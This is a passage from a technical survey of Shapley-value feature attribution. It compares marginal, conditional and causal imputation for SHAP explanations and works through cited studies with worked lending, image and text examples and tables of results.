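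The first experiment used three features drawn from a Gaussian distribution, one of them with a coefficient of zero. The second used ten features, three with coefficients of zero. In both, the other coefficients and the dependence between features were random. The third used smartphone sensor data with 10,299 records and 561 features. Each run used four randomly chosen features and a linear model trained to predict one from the other three. Each experiment had 1,000 runs, and the marginal attributions came closer to the yardstick.

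When feature j joins the kept set S of a linear model, its real value replaces its average, so the marginal v(S) changes by αⱼ(xⱼ − 𝔼[Xⱼ]) whatever else is in S. This change is the yardstick, and it therefore equals the marginal Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee had already given the same formula for linear models with independent features. The only error left comes from estimating the mean from a sample. That error disappears when the coefficient is zero, which explains why the most precise marginal results came from the features with zero coefficients.

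For the lender, the yardstick gives income 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 and home ownership 0, so the conditional attributions of 3.5 and 1.5 are errors by its definition. The experiments show how far the definitions diverge on correlated data, but the case for preferring one still depends on the causal argument.

### What the software does

Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal average, which Lundberg and Lee had used only to approximate the conditional average, was the right definition. They also concluded that researchers who tried to get closer to the conditional average were making SHAP worse.

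*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) says that at the time, SHAP's program for tree models computed conditional averages by default, by walking through each tree. Where the tree splits on a kept feature, the program follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. Where it splits on a removed feature, the program follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each. The tree already stores these counts, so the user doesn't have to supply background data.

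This tree-path method can give either the marginal or the conditional result, depending on how the tree is built. Suppose the lender's model is a tree with a single split, on income. With only home ownership kept, the program follows both income branches with equal weight, so v({2}) is 5, as under marginal imputation. Now suppose the tree splits on home ownership first and then on income on each side. Every applicant still gets the same score, but with only home ownership kept, the program follows the owners' branch, where 80% of the training examples have a high income. This raises v({2}) to 8 and changes the attributions from (5, 0) to (3.5, 1.5).

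Janzing and colleagues noted that SHAP's developers had since changed the tree program in line with their argument. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* adds that SHAP's original authors came to favour the marginal definition for its causal interpretation.

According to SHAP's documentation, its tree program now defaults to marginal imputation if the user supplies background data and to the tree-path method otherwise. This automatic setting arrived with version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025. Another package, shapiq, uses the tree-path method unless the user asks for the marginal one. Two analysts who keep the default settings can therefore both report "SHAP values" for the same trees while using different definitions.

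### Whom the background data contain

With marginal imputation, a feature's credit depends on how unusual its value is in the background data. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a flaw. In their example, the model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2. Suppose 90% of people have a 2 for the first feature and 50% for the second. Someone with a 2 for both gets attributions of 0.1 and 0.5, although the model treats the features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value contributes more to this person's difference from the average. That seems right, since the attributions explain that difference, but it means that the explanation depends on the population used for comparison.

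Chen, Lundberg and Lee demonstrate this with a neural network that predicts whether someone will die within fifteen years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, the explanation attributed much of his prediction to age and sex, because that population includes many women and younger people. When they compared him with other older men, it attributed none to sex and less to age, and physical activity became much more important. An active 74-year-old man stands out more among men his age, who are less active than the general population. An epidemiologist would probably find the second comparison more useful. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend choosing comparison groups by age and sex, which patients can't change.

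### The same prediction, explained five times

After choosing a population, the user has to decide how many of its records to use. More records take more computing time. SHAP's standard tool for filling in tables, Independent, keeps at most 100 records by default and takes a sample if the user supplies more. Since version 0.52, released in May 2026, SHAP has logged a message when it does this.

Hwang and colleagues tested how much explanations vary with 100 background records. They kept the model and the input fixed, drew the background data five times and compared all ten pairs of explanations. They did this for four datasets and five kinds of model. With random draws and the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, the three top-ranked features often changed:

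| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and two explanations of that prediction shared no top-three features. One listed the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, and the other listed savings, checking account and credit history. This case was extreme, but a typical applicant in that dataset had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

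The attributions themselves moved little. Hwang and colleagues compared the size of the changes with the differences between randomly generated explanations, and almost no pair differed by more than that reference. But when several features have nearly equal attributions, a small change is enough to reorder them, which matters to a refused applicant who receives only the top reasons.

Larger backgrounds reduced the disagreement. With 1,600 records, the share of differing top threes on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%. On the Diabetes data, using all 313 training records nearly eliminated the disagreement. On German Credit, about 9–13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks, even with the full training data. Sixteen features form 65,536 sets of kept features, and the program evaluated at most 1,024 of them, so the background wasn't the only source of variation.

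For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests summarising the data with k-means, which groups similar records into clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations using 100 such centres varied much less between runs than those using random samples, but often disagreed with explanations based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons when k-means was used and 6% when random samples were used.

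Replacing a cluster with its centre changes v(S). Suppose three applicants have debts of 10, 20 and 60, and the model outputs 1 for a debt above 50 and 0 otherwise. The average output is 1/3. The mean debt is 30, which the program rounds to the nearest observed value, 20, for which the model outputs 0. Hwang and colleagues therefore say the clustered background defines a different target. Averaging over many random samples brings the result closer to the full-data explanation, whereas repeating k-means with the same number of clusters mostly reproduces the explanation for the clustered population.

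## Draw replacements that fit the kept values

Using more background records makes a marginal explanation more stable, but it can still include applicants who could not exist. If the explainer keeps an age of 20 and draws the other values at random, some applicants will have 30 years of work experience. The model's scores for them count as much in the explanation as any others. Conditional imputation draws the missing experience only from people aged 20, so the model scores applicants a lender might actually see.

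People call this approach "true to the data" for a further reason, which concerns the meaning of v(S). Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, note that the conditional average is the best prediction of the model's output for someone who knows only the kept values, where "best" means the smallest average squared error. Suppose an observer knows only that the lender's applicant owns a home. Four in five home owners score 10 and the rest score 0, so a guess of c has an expected squared error of

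$$0.8\,(10-c)^2+0.2\,(0-c)^2$$

The error is smallest at c = 8, the conditional value v({2}), where it equals 16. The marginal value, 5, has an error of 25 because it is computed as if home ownership and income were unrelated. Under conditional imputation, an attribution therefore measures how far the best guess moves when the observer learns the feature's value, averaged over every order in which the values could be learned.

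### Explanations with a known answer

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compared the two imputations on artificial data with a known right explanation. The data had 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, all the features are noisy copies of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five features copy the opposite value, so an outlier might have five features near 0 and fifteen near 1.

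An outlier detector trained on these records classified all of them correctly. The first five features determine whether a record is an outlier, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the largest attributions. With marginal imputation, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at very low noise and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional imputation had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

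The marginal errors came from outliers that the imputation had created. If we keep only features 7 to 12 of the record with five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, all six values are near 1, which is normal. Marginal imputation fills the other 14 places from a random record, and about half of all records are almost all zeros. When it draws one of these, the mixture of ones and zeros looks like an outlier, although it contains none of the five odd values. Conditional imputation fills the gaps with values near 1 and produces an ordinary record.

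This is a strong result, but the test favors conditional imputation in two ways. The detector is designed to react to strange combinations of values, whereas in a linear model a feature's value adds the same amount whatever the other values are. Frye and colleagues also drew the replacements from the exact distribution that generated the data, which nobody can do with real records.

### Two models that behave alike

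Conditional imputation runs a model only on realistic inputs, so two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same explanation. Suppose an application form records both sex and a title, Mr or Ms, and the two always match. A programmer can rewrite a model that uses sex so that it uses the title instead, and every real applicant will get the same score as before. In general, if feature 1 can be calculated from the others as x₁ = h(x₂, …, xₙ), then

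$$\tilde f(x_2,\dots,x_n)=f\bigl(h(x_2,\dots,x_n),\,x_2,\dots,x_n\bigr)$$

gives the same output as f on real data without using x₁. Marginal imputation gives sex no credit in the rewritten model. Frye and colleagues object that the rewritten model has the same gender bias as the original.

Frye and colleagues tested this with census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether someone earned more than $50,000, and it was right 85% of the time. They then trained it further, with a penalty for any change in the output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new version was just as accurate and made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The average attribution for sex fell to zero under marginal imputation, while the two versions had similar explanations under conditional imputation.

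An auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still reflect sex has reason to prefer the conditional result, though it doesn't show whether the program uses the sex field. The 98.5% figure may also make the two networks look more alike than they are, because someone whose probability of a high income drops from 30% to 20% still gets the prediction "no".

### What predicts the outcome

If a model is as accurate as the data allow, conditional attributions describe both the model and the outcome. Such a model outputs the true probability of the outcome given all the features. Averaging its output over everyone who shares the kept values gives the true probability given those values alone, so v(S) measures how well the kept features predict the outcome.

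Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict whether someone had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, and it was 82.2% accurate. They then trained a new forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data, while SHAP's tree-path method roughly followed the marginal attributions.

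This agreement is a strong argument for conditional imputation if a scientist wants to know which answers predict LSD use, but it matters less to an engineer looking for a fault in one particular forest.

Averaged attributions can also be hard to interpret when the imputed records are unrealistic. Frye and colleagues trained a network to classify abalone, a kind of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age from eight physical characteristics, including four weights and three lengths that rise and fall together. A feature's attributions, averaged over the data in the right way, should give its share of the model's accuracy. Marginal imputation gave one measurement a large negative share, as if the network would do better without it, while conditional imputation gave only positive shares.

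On handwritten digits, the conditional attributions followed the pen strokes, while the marginal ones were fainter and spread over the whole area. Frye and colleagues count this in favour of the conditional method, but a clearer picture is weak evidence by itself, since an explanation can match what people expect without matching the network. More informative is their finding that, under marginal imputation, pixels received credit mainly when nearly all the others were already in place. When fewer pixels were kept, the network's input was a jumble of two digits.

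### Exact matches run out

For the drug survey, Frye and colleagues could estimate the conditional average from people with the same answers, because ten yes-or-no questions allow only 1,024 combinations. Most tables have far fewer exact matches, and if no one else shares any of an applicant's values, exact matching gives every feature the same attribution.

In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is f(x, y) = y² and the input is (5, 5). Almost all other records are split equally between (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the average output v is about 2.5 when neither feature is kept. Once either x or y is kept, only (5, 5) matches, and v rises to 25. Each feature gets half of the 22.5-point difference, although x doesn't appear in the formula.

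A tiny disturbance can have the same effect on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. Exact matching gave the ten features different attributions. But after they added a little noise to the data, no two patients shared a value, and every feature got the same attribution. They also tried matching patients whose values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. This made the method less sensitive, but the two tolerances gave different attributions, and there was no clear reason to prefer either.

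### Modelling the missing values

Most practical methods use a statistical model of how the features vary together. The simplest, which Aas and colleagues describe, assumes that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-feature version of the bell curve. The removed features then have a Gaussian distribution too. With one kept feature k and one removed feature r, the replacements for r have the mean m and the standard deviation s:

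$$m=\mu_r+\rho\,\frac{s_r}{s_k}\,(x_k-\mu_k),\qquad s=s_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Here μ is a feature's average, s with a subscript is its standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between the two features, all estimated from the training data. With more than two features, matrices of variances and covariances replace these single numbers.

Suppose age averages 40 years and work experience 18, both have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.9. For a 60-year-old, the formula gives an average experience of 18 + 0.9 × 20 = 36 years, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and the program draws replacements from that distribution. For a 20-year-old, the average is 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0, so half of the draws will be negative, which is impossible for years of experience, even though the formula matches the correlation.

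A Gaussian copula avoids this by separating the link between features from the range of each one. It works in three steps:

1. Convert each value to its rank in the data, and convert the rank to the corresponding point on a standard bell curve.
2. Draw the removed features on this new scale with the Gaussian formula.
3. Convert each draw back to a rank, and use the real value that has this rank.

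Imputed experience can no longer be negative unless someone in the data has negative experience. But the copula still assumes that the features' ranks are related as they would be in a Gaussian distribution, which is wrong if, for example, two features move together only when both are low.

Aas and colleagues also offer a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It takes replacements from the training records most similar to the applicant on the kept features. Each record gets the weight

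$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where D is its distance from the applicant, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the kept features. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. At σ = 0.1, a record at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.61 and a record at distance 0.3 has a weight of 0.01. The value function is the weighted average of the model's outputs.

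A small σ makes the average noisy because it depends on a few records, while a very large σ weights all records equally and turns the method into marginal imputation. Close neighbours become rare as the kept set grows, so in their experiments Aas and colleagues used neighbours for kept sets of up to three features and the Gaussian formula or the copula for larger sets.

A variational autoencoder can learn more complicated patterns. It has two neural networks, an encoder that compresses a record into a short code and a decoder that turns codes back into records. Frye and colleagues add a second encoder that receives only the kept features, and train it to produce codes like those from the complete record. To impute, this encoder turns the kept values into a distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution into a full set of plausible values. One trained autoencoder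 handles any set of kept features and works for any model that uses the same data.

### Predicting the average directly

The Shapley formula uses only v(S), not the replacement values. The conditional average is the best prediction of f(x) from the kept features, so an explainer can estimate it by ordinary regression. The explainer runs the original model on complete training records, then trains a second model to predict those outputs from the features in S alone, so the original model never runs on an imputed record.

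With eight features, there are 254 kept sets besides the empty and the full one, and each needs its own regression. The alternative is to train a single regression model on records with some features blanked out. Training it on every record with every possible set of blanks would turn 1,000 records into 254,000 rows, or more than 65 million with 16 features. Frye and colleagues instead trained a neural network on randomly chosen sets of blanks.

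They compared methods by the average squared difference between the estimated v(S) and the model's actual output f(x). This score can't reach zero, because the kept features don't fully determine the output, but it is useful because it equals the error of the best possible prediction plus the squared distance between the estimate and the true conditional average. In the lender example, the marginal error of 25 is the unavoidable 16 plus (8 − 5)² = 9.

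| Data | Marginal draws | Autoencoder | Regression network | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

On the drug survey, exact matching gives the lowest possible score, and the regression network almost reached it. The autoencoder's excess error was 0.0100, about half of the 0.0198 for marginal draws. The regression network also needed only about a tenth as many runs of the explained model as the autoencoder to reach the same precision, but it has to be retrained for each new model.

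The score can't be used to judge whether conditional imputation is the right choice, because it takes the conditional average as its target. The same is true of the simulations by Aas and colleagues, in which marginal imputation did worse than all the other methods once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues similarly used a benchmark that assumes the marginal answer is correct.

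### How accurate and how slow

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) tested these approaches on artificial data whose true conditional attributions could be calculated. The study used eight Gaussian features, 1,000 training records and 250 cases to explain, and varied feature correlation and model complexity.

With correlated features, the Gaussian formula and the copula were usually the most accurate, as expected on Gaussian data. The accuracy of the regressions depended on how well they suited the explained model. When that model was linear, a separate linear regression for each kept set gave the best results among the regressions, but it did badly whenever the model multiplied features together. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up flexible curves of weighted sums of the features, did much better on such models.

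With only 100 training records, marginal imputation moved up the ranking. It gives a biased estimate of the conditional average, but it doesn't require learning a distribution, which the other methods do poorly from so few records. Someone with a small dataset may gain little from a conditional method, even if the conditional average is the right quantity to estimate.

Olsen and colleagues also measured computing time for a model with curved effects and interactions:

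| Method | Training | Explaining 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 5 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Gaussian formula | none | 37 minutes |
| Copula | none | 41 minutes |
| Weighted neighbours | 4 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Autoencoder | 56 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1 minute 39 seconds | under 1 second |
| Separate random forests | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
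| One network for all kept sets (Frye's design) | 14 hours | 2 seconds |

The methods that draw replacements spend most of their time running the explained model. With 250 cases, 254 kept sets and 250 draws for each, they run it 15,875,000 times. The regressions run it only once per training record, but some of them take a long time to train. The network's 14 hours include a search for good settings. Skipping that search would cut its training time to about a sixth but make the network somewhat less accurate. A bank that explains thousands of decisions by the same model can spread the training time over all of them. An analyst with a handful of cases would do better with the Gaussian formula or weighted neighbours.

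Tabular foundation models reduce the computation needed for separate regressions. One such model, TabPFN, is a neural network trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a table of examples and a set of new cases, it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN to predict the explained model's outputs for each kept set in turn.

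The study repeated the tests by Olsen and colleagues on five real datasets. The table gives the average squared difference between v(S) and the model's output. The TabPFN figure is the best among the versions that treat each kept set separately.

| Data | Features | Marginal draws | Autoencoder | Random forests | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features only | 7 | 8.679 | 1.182 | 1.239 | 1.135 |
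| Abalone, all features | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.259 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

On the abalone data, where the average correlation is 0.89, marginal draws had more than seven times the error of any other method in the table. TabPFN had the lowest errors on the first three rows. With all the abalone features, it took about 4 minutes, compared with nearly 12 hours for the autoencoder. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the autoencoder on an ordinary one, so the hardware explains part of that difference.

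According to the abstract, TabPFN is only marginally worse than the best method where it doesn't win. That is fair for the income data, where it took three days instead of 35, but not for the wine data, where its versions had errors between 0.129 and 0.145. The worst version did no better than ignoring the correlations, and random forests had about half the error. The model being explained on the wine data was also a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and TabPFN did worse on such models in the simulations too. Both studies recommend estimating v(S) with a regression that resembles the explained model.

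These methods are becoming easier to use. Aas and colleagues published theirs in the R package shapr, and shapiq offers Gaussian, copula and generative imputation as well as marginal draws.

### Confidence intervals that fail when features overlap

Estimates of conditional distributions are uncertain, but the usual software returns attributions without a margin of error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* develops confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a dataset, though not for its attribution in a single prediction. Importance here means how much knowing the feature reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output, averaged with the Shapley weights.

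The method fits a Gaussian copula on part of the data and calculates importance on the rest, then repeats this with different parts until it has calculated importance for every record. It also corrects a bias from squaring. If v̂ is an average of B random draws, (f − v̂)² is too large on average because squaring stops positive and negative errors in v̂ from cancelling out. The method splits the draws into two halves, averages each to get v̂ₐ and v̂_b, and uses (f − v̂ₐ)(f − v̂_b) instead. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel out on average.

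With 500 records and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91–96% of simulations. That is close to what they should do. The study then raised the correlation between two of the features:

| Correlation | Coverage for feature 1 | Coverage for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

The intervals became too narrow because the formula for the standard error understated how much the estimates varied. Adding more data did not fix this. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when two features were linked in a way that a Gaussian copula can't represent. This weakness matters because correlated features are the reason people choose conditional imputation. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the study recommends reporting one importance score for the whole group of features, or estimating the standard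 error by resampling the data.

### Inpainting pictures and completing sentences

In a photograph, the removed features are patches of pixels, and programs called inpainting models can fill them with plausible replacements. Frye and colleagues cite earlier work on image explanations that respect the data distribution, by Chang and colleagues (2019) and by Agarwal, Schonfeld and Nguyen (2019). For text, a language model can assign a probability to every word that might fill a gap. The explainer runs the classifier with each likely word in the gap and averages the outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

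Both kinds of generator can put back what the explainer has removed. If the explainer cuts the face out of a photograph of a dog, a good inpainting model will use the ears, legs and fur around the hole to paint another dog's face. The classifier still outputs "dog", so the face seems unimportant. Zeiler and Fergus's grey square had the opposite fault, because it removed the face but also made the picture strange.

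The same thing happens in a film review that reads "The plot is dull and the acting is terrible". Suppose a classifier gives it a 98% probability of being negative, and the explainer removes "terrible". With "The plot is dull" still in place, a language model might fill the gap with words such as "bad" and "wooden" 80% of the time and with kinder words 20% of the time. If the classifier's output is 96% for the first group and 60% for the second, the average is 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 60 = 88.8%. Removing the harshest word in the review therefore lowers the output by only about 9 points.

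How much credit a feature loses depends on how the method combines the classifier's outputs. Suppose the dog's face and body are the only two patches, and the generator can restore either one from the other. The classifier's output is 0.1 with neither patch and 0.9 in every other case. If the explainer removes one patch at a time, the output stays at 0.9 and both patches get zero. The Shapley value averages what each patch adds when it is added first, which is 0.8, and second, which is 0, so each patch gets 0.4.

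Neither result is a mistake under the conditional definition. An observer who can already see the body learns little from the face. But a developer who wants to know whether the classifier uses the face could take the zero to mean that it doesn't. The generator also fills the hole according to its own training data, so if that data differs from the classifier's training data, the explanation will partly reflect the difference.

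Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, avoid restoring the object by telling the generator to leave it out. They study vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, and measure an object's importance by how much the description changes when the object is gone. They gave an image editor, Nano Banana 2, each photograph with one object marked in red and instructed it to remove that object. Fourteen people then checked the results, and the researchers discarded pictures in which the object remained. The final set had 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions. This method is not strictly conditional imputation, because the editor must produce a scene without the object even when the surroundings suggest it should be there.

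When a fishing rod was removed from one scene, people saw a pile of rubbish instead of fishing equipment. The vision-language models often still inferred fishing from the remaining objects, and some described the removed object as if it were still in the picture. If a model's description changes little after an object is removed, the object may have been unimportant, or the model may have inferred what was missing.

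Wen and colleagues also checked whether their findings depended on the image editor. In the main experiment, two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the 19 vision-language models matched people in only 57–65%. The models also gave more weight than people did to large and central objects, and less to whether an object was a person. Wen and colleagues then remade all 1,306 edited pictures with MAT, an older inpainting model that works differently and sometimes leaves visible traces. The gap between people and models remained, as did the differences in what they gave weight to.

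An editor can also change parts of the picture outside the marked area. When Nano Banana 2 removed a television, the pink glow on the wall behind it disappeared too. Wen and colleagues found that such changes were only weakly correlated with the object's size (−0.17) and didn't explain why the models gave large objects so much weight.

These checks support conclusions about averages over many scenes, but the averages could stay the same even if the most important object changed in some pictures. Anyone who explains a single photograph this way should therefore repeat the explanation with a second inpainting model and compare the results.

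## Limit replacements by causal or other knowledge

Conditional imputation lets every correlation in the data influence the replacements. When the explainer keeps the fact that the lender's applicant owns a home, it draws the missing income from the incomes of home owners, regardless of why they earn more. A high income may have allowed them to buy, or rich parents may have paid for both the house and the education that led to the high income. The records can look the same either way. Some researchers therefore argue that deciding which values should change together requires knowledge about the world beyond the data.

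The best-known proposal comes from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*. Their value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\;\big|\;do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues start from the same formula but intervene on the program's inputs, as if a clerk typed "owner" into a form and left the income field alone. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the world, imagining that the person actually becomes a home owner and that everything home ownership causes changes too.

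The program draws replacements for the removed features in causal order. It draws each feature from its distribution given its direct causes, using the applicant's real values for kept causes and the values already drawn for removed ones. Keeping a feature therefore changes the draws for its effects but not for its causes.

### One dataset, four causal stories

In the lender example, the score uses only income, so the causal assumption affects only v({2}), the average score when only home ownership is kept. If owning a home doesn't affect income, v({2}) stays at 5. If it does, and nothing else links the two, v({2}) is 8, the average score of actual owners.

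| Why income and ownership go together | v({2}) | φ₁ (income) | φ₂ (home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income leads to ownership | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A common cause, such as rich parents, leads to both | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ownership leads to income, with no common cause | 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Each leads to the other | 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The lender's data are identical in all four rows. Ownership could also raise income a little, with rich parents accounting for the rest. Then v({2}) might be 6.5, and the attributions would be 4.25 and 0.75.

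Heskes and colleagues split each attribution into a direct effect, which comes from putting the feature's own value into the model, and an indirect effect, which comes from the resulting change in the other features. Suppose ownership leads to income. When ownership joins the kept set first, the average score rises from 5 to 8, and all 3 points are indirect because the formula ignores ownership. When it joins second, income is already fixed, so the score doesn't change. Averaging the two orders gives ownership an attribution of 1.5, all of it indirect. Income gets 3.5, which is entirely direct.

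They also show that marginal and conditional imputation are special cases. Causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones if hidden common causes explain every link between the features, and the conditional ones if all the features influence one another. Anyone who reads a marginal or conditional explanation as a statement about causes in the world is making the corresponding assumption, perhaps without noticing.

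Knowing how features cause one another doesn't determine how to divide the credit among them. An earlier method, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If ownership leads to income, ownership gets 3 points and income gets 2, so ownership gets the larger share even though it isn't in the formula. Heskes and colleagues point out that adding a causal arrow can also change this method's values when the arrow represents no effect. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". For an output of 1, each feature gets 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2.

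Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to both versions. Causal Shapley values sometimes set an effect to its observed value without doing the same for the cause that helped produce it, while the asymmetric version never gives a cause credit for its interaction with its effect. Their alternative gives credit to each arrow in the causal graph instead of each feature. They show that it is the only method with four properties they consider essential, but two of these restate their own objections, so the result will mainly persuade people who already share those objections.

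### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained a model on seven features: the time trend, two measures of the season, and four of the weather. They assumed that the trend comes first in the causal order, the season next and the weather last, and left the four weather features unordered.

The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012, when it was 13 degrees Celsius, and 6,241 for December 3, when it was 13.27 degrees. About 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. With marginal imputation, the two days got almost the same explanation, based mainly on temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values put most of the weight on the season. Causal Shapley values gave weight to both temperature and season, and the explanations for the two days differed.

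Heskes and colleagues find the causal version the most natural, because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances. However, they did not test this on users, and they concede that people may prefer to credit the root cause when events happen in sequence.

Artificial data allow a stricter test because the true causal effects are known. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compared rankings of features with the true effects of intervening on them. Their causal method ranked the features that have no causes of their own almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values did nearly as well. Conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse. The causal methods used the true mechanisms that generated the data, so the test shows how they perform when the causal knowledge is correct. Michiels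 and colleagues add that such methods are not meant for debugging a model's peculiarities.

### Throw away unrealistic inputs

An intervention can still produce an input that hardly ever occurs. ManifoldShap, which Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose, keeps the intervention but counts only inputs inside a region Z that the user considers realistic:

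$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\;\big|\;do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in Z\bigr]$$

When the intervention is on the program's inputs, this means drawing replacements as in marginal imputation, discarding any resulting inputs that fall outside the region Z, and averaging the model's output over the rest. The region can contain every input above some minimum probability density, or it can be the smallest region that holds, for example, 99.9% of the data. A classifier trained to tell real records from altered ones can also define the region.

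The choice of cut-off can change how credit is divided between features. In the lender example, applicants with a high income and no home and applicants with a low income and a home each make up 10% of the total. A cut-off of 5% discards neither group and leaves the marginal attributions at (5, 0). A cut-off of 20% discards both. Keeping either feature then forces the other to match, so v({1}) and v({2}) are both 10, and the attributions become (2.5, 2.5), which gives home ownership half the credit even though the formula doesn't use it.

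Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region makes the explanation less dependent on the model's behaviour on strange inputs, but also moves it further from the pure effect of the intervention.

They measured both sides using two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that depended only on the first. Across 500 inputs, the plain intervention never ranked the unused feature above the used one, while ManifoldShap did so for 4% and conditional imputation for more than 30%. They then made the model depend on the second feature as well, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data, so its test error remained zero. With this change, the plain intervention ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

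They also used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a dataset on crime in US communities. For each dataset, they built a classifier that used only race for realistic inputs and only invented columns, which were correlated with race, for all others. Marginal and conditional imputation both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked an invented column first. The test favored ManifoldShap because it discarded inputs using the same region that determined when the classifier switched to the invented columns. An auditor facing a dishonest vendor would have to guess the boundary of that region.

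### Enforce rules that are known exactly

Some combinations of feature values are impossible by definition, so they can be excluded without estimating density. Many tables come from databases whose rules identify such combinations, and *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses those rules. In the paper's example, a loan applicant is 35, and the table also records life stage, which depends only on age. Ordinary SHAP can keep the applicant's age but copy the life stage "older" from a 63-year-old, whereas RelShap has to fill in "middle". For this applicant, the attribution of life stage fell from 0.23 with ordinary SHAP to zero with RelShap, and age replaced it as the most important feature.

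RelShap collects rules from the database's declared constraints, the query that produced the table, and patterns in the data. It allows only replacements that satisfy the rules the user has accepted. Where no rule applies, it uses marginal imputation by default.

Lee and colleagues tested it on a model that predicted approval for anyone over 50. The model also added an amount that depended on life stage whenever age and life stage contradicted each other. No real record triggered this addition, so age should always have ranked first.

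| Method | Kept sets that led to a contradiction | Always ranked age first? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 31.8% | No |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% | No |
| Conditional imputation | 4.8% | No |
| RelShap | 0% | Yes |

The model misbehaved only on inputs that RelShap never gives it, so the test guaranteed RelShap a perfect result. That advantage is fair if the rule has no exceptions, as with a rule that defines life stage by age.

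The full study covered nine datasets and four kinds of model. With ordinary methods, 64–74% of the kept sets broke at least one rule on the datasets where the only rules were dependencies like this. Enforcing such dependencies replaced about one of the top three features on average. The real data had no known right answer, and Lee and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the new explanations better.

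Rules that a program discovers from a small table may be coincidences, and the explanations will reflect them. RelShap also has an optional mode that traces a row back to its source records. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so keeping the age also fixes that person's employment and total transactions. This is equivalent to exact matching, which gives every feature the same credit when all the values are unique.

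### A large breakfast and diabetes

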